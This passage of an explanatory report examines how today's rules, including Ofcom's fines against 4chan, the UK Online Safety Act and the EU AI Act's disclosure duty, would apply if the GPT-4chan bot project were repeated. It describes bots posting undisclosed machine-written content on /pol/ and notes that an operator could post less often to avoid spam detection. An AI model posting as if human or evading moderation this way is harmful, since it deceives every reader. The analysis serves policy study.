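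The Act would therefore treat GPT-4chan's posts like anyone else's. 4chan would have to assess the risk of illegal content on its boards, take proportionate measures against it, and remove illegal posts quickly once it knew about them. The offences covered include stirring up racial hatred. Much of what appears on /pol/ is offensive but lawful, however, and the Act gives adults no right to be told that a machine wrote a post. A site that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, including abuse based on race or religion. That duty would address part of Oakden-Rayner's complaint about teenagers reading the bots' posts.

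#### What Ofcom has fined 4chan for

On 14 April 2025, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, asked 4chan for its assessment of illegal content and received no reply. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June. Its case page, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025, since updated), records fines in October 2025 and March 2026.

| Failure | Date of fine | Fixed penalty | Further penalty per day |
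|---|---|---|---|
| Did not answer two requests for information | October 2025 | £20,000 | £100 |
| Did not carry out a proper assessment of illegal content | March 2026 | £50,000 | £200 |
| Did not explain in its terms how it protects users from illegal content | March 2026 | £20,000 | £100 |
| Did not keep children from pornography with effective age checks | March 2026 | £450,000 | £500 |

The fixed penalties total £540,000, five-sixths of it for the lack of age checks. Daily penalties, each lasting up to 60 days, could add at most £54,000. No penalty is for bots or for leaving a particular hateful post online. Ofcom also set out to examine whether 4chan meets its duties to limit and remove illegal content, but the fines so far concern only paperwork, terms and age checks. They give little indication of how Ofcom would judge 4chan's handling of a bot.

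#### Whether the fines have any effect

4chan had not paid its earlier penalties when it received the largest fine, and it responded to that one with a picture of a hamster, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, also sued Ofcom in Washington. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit in September 2026 because Ofcom has foreign sovereign immunity, which shields foreign states and their agencies from most lawsuits.

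4chan lost the case, but some of the judge's remarks help it. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) quotes the judge's observation that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks don't bind other judges because they weren't needed to decide the case. But 4chan told the court that it has no presence outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to go to an American court to collect the money.

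Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover the money. Her statement was conditional and concerned only the money, though Byrne calls it an admission of defeat. Ofcom can also ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment and advertising companies to stop serving it.

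Like 4chan, most providers fined by Ofcom have not paid. Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee by letter that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). It had received £135,000, less than 2% of the total, from two of them. Griffiths says Ofcom had concentrated on small, risky services, mostly based overseas, and he expects larger companies with British assets to pay more readily. The low figure is therefore better evidence about sites like 4chan than about X.

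Ofcom can seek to block a site that hasn't paid only if the site is also breaking its other duties at the time. Griffiths asked Parliament to consider removing that limit. It may not matter for 4chan, because Ofcom found in March 2026 that the site's failures were continuing. In October, Byrne still described a block as something Ofcom might try. He said 4chan had already accepted that risk, and he expects readers to get around blocks with VPNs.

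Blocking 4chan in Britain would be a crude response to a bot, because it would keep many British readers from every post on the site, including those written by people, and would not protect readers elsewhere. It would also be slow. Ofcom took six months to get from its first letter to its first fine, while Kilcher's bots wrote all their posts in about three days.

### GPT-4chan under today's rules

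Suppose someone repeated the project now, running the same bots on the same board, then posting a video and releasing the model publicly.

| Rule | Would it cover the project? | Who would act? | At what stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan's ban on bots and proxies | Yes | 4chan's moderators | During posting, if they noticed |
| Hugging Face's content policy | Probably | Hugging Face, most likely after complaints | After upload |
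| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Probably | A national authority | After the operator was identified |
| California's bot law | No, without a commercial or electoral aim | Nobody | None |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes for illegal posts, but it has no rule against secrecy | 4chan, supervised by Ofcom | After posting |

Only 4chan could have stopped the bots while they were running. Kilcher ran them in May and published the model in June, so Hugging Face could not have stopped them even with today's policy and a working gating tool. He had built them from GPT-J and a public archive, neither of which would have looked as alarming as a finished /pol/ model. Gating would have kept the model from some imitators, but it would not have prevented the bots' 30,000 posts.

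On Reddit or X, the same bots would be more likely to be caught early, since ten new accounts posting once a minute look like spam whatever they write. An operator could respond by posting less. At one post an hour each, ten bots would write 720 posts in three days instead of 30,000. The lower volume would do less harm, but the posts would still deceive each person who read them.

The biggest legal change since 2022 is the EU's disclosure duty, because it makes it an offence for a provider not to disclose that its bot is a bot, without proof that the posts were illegal or harmed a reader. The duty would matter most to someone like Kilcher, who is publicly known and made a video explaining what he did, and would pose little risk to an operator who never made such a video.
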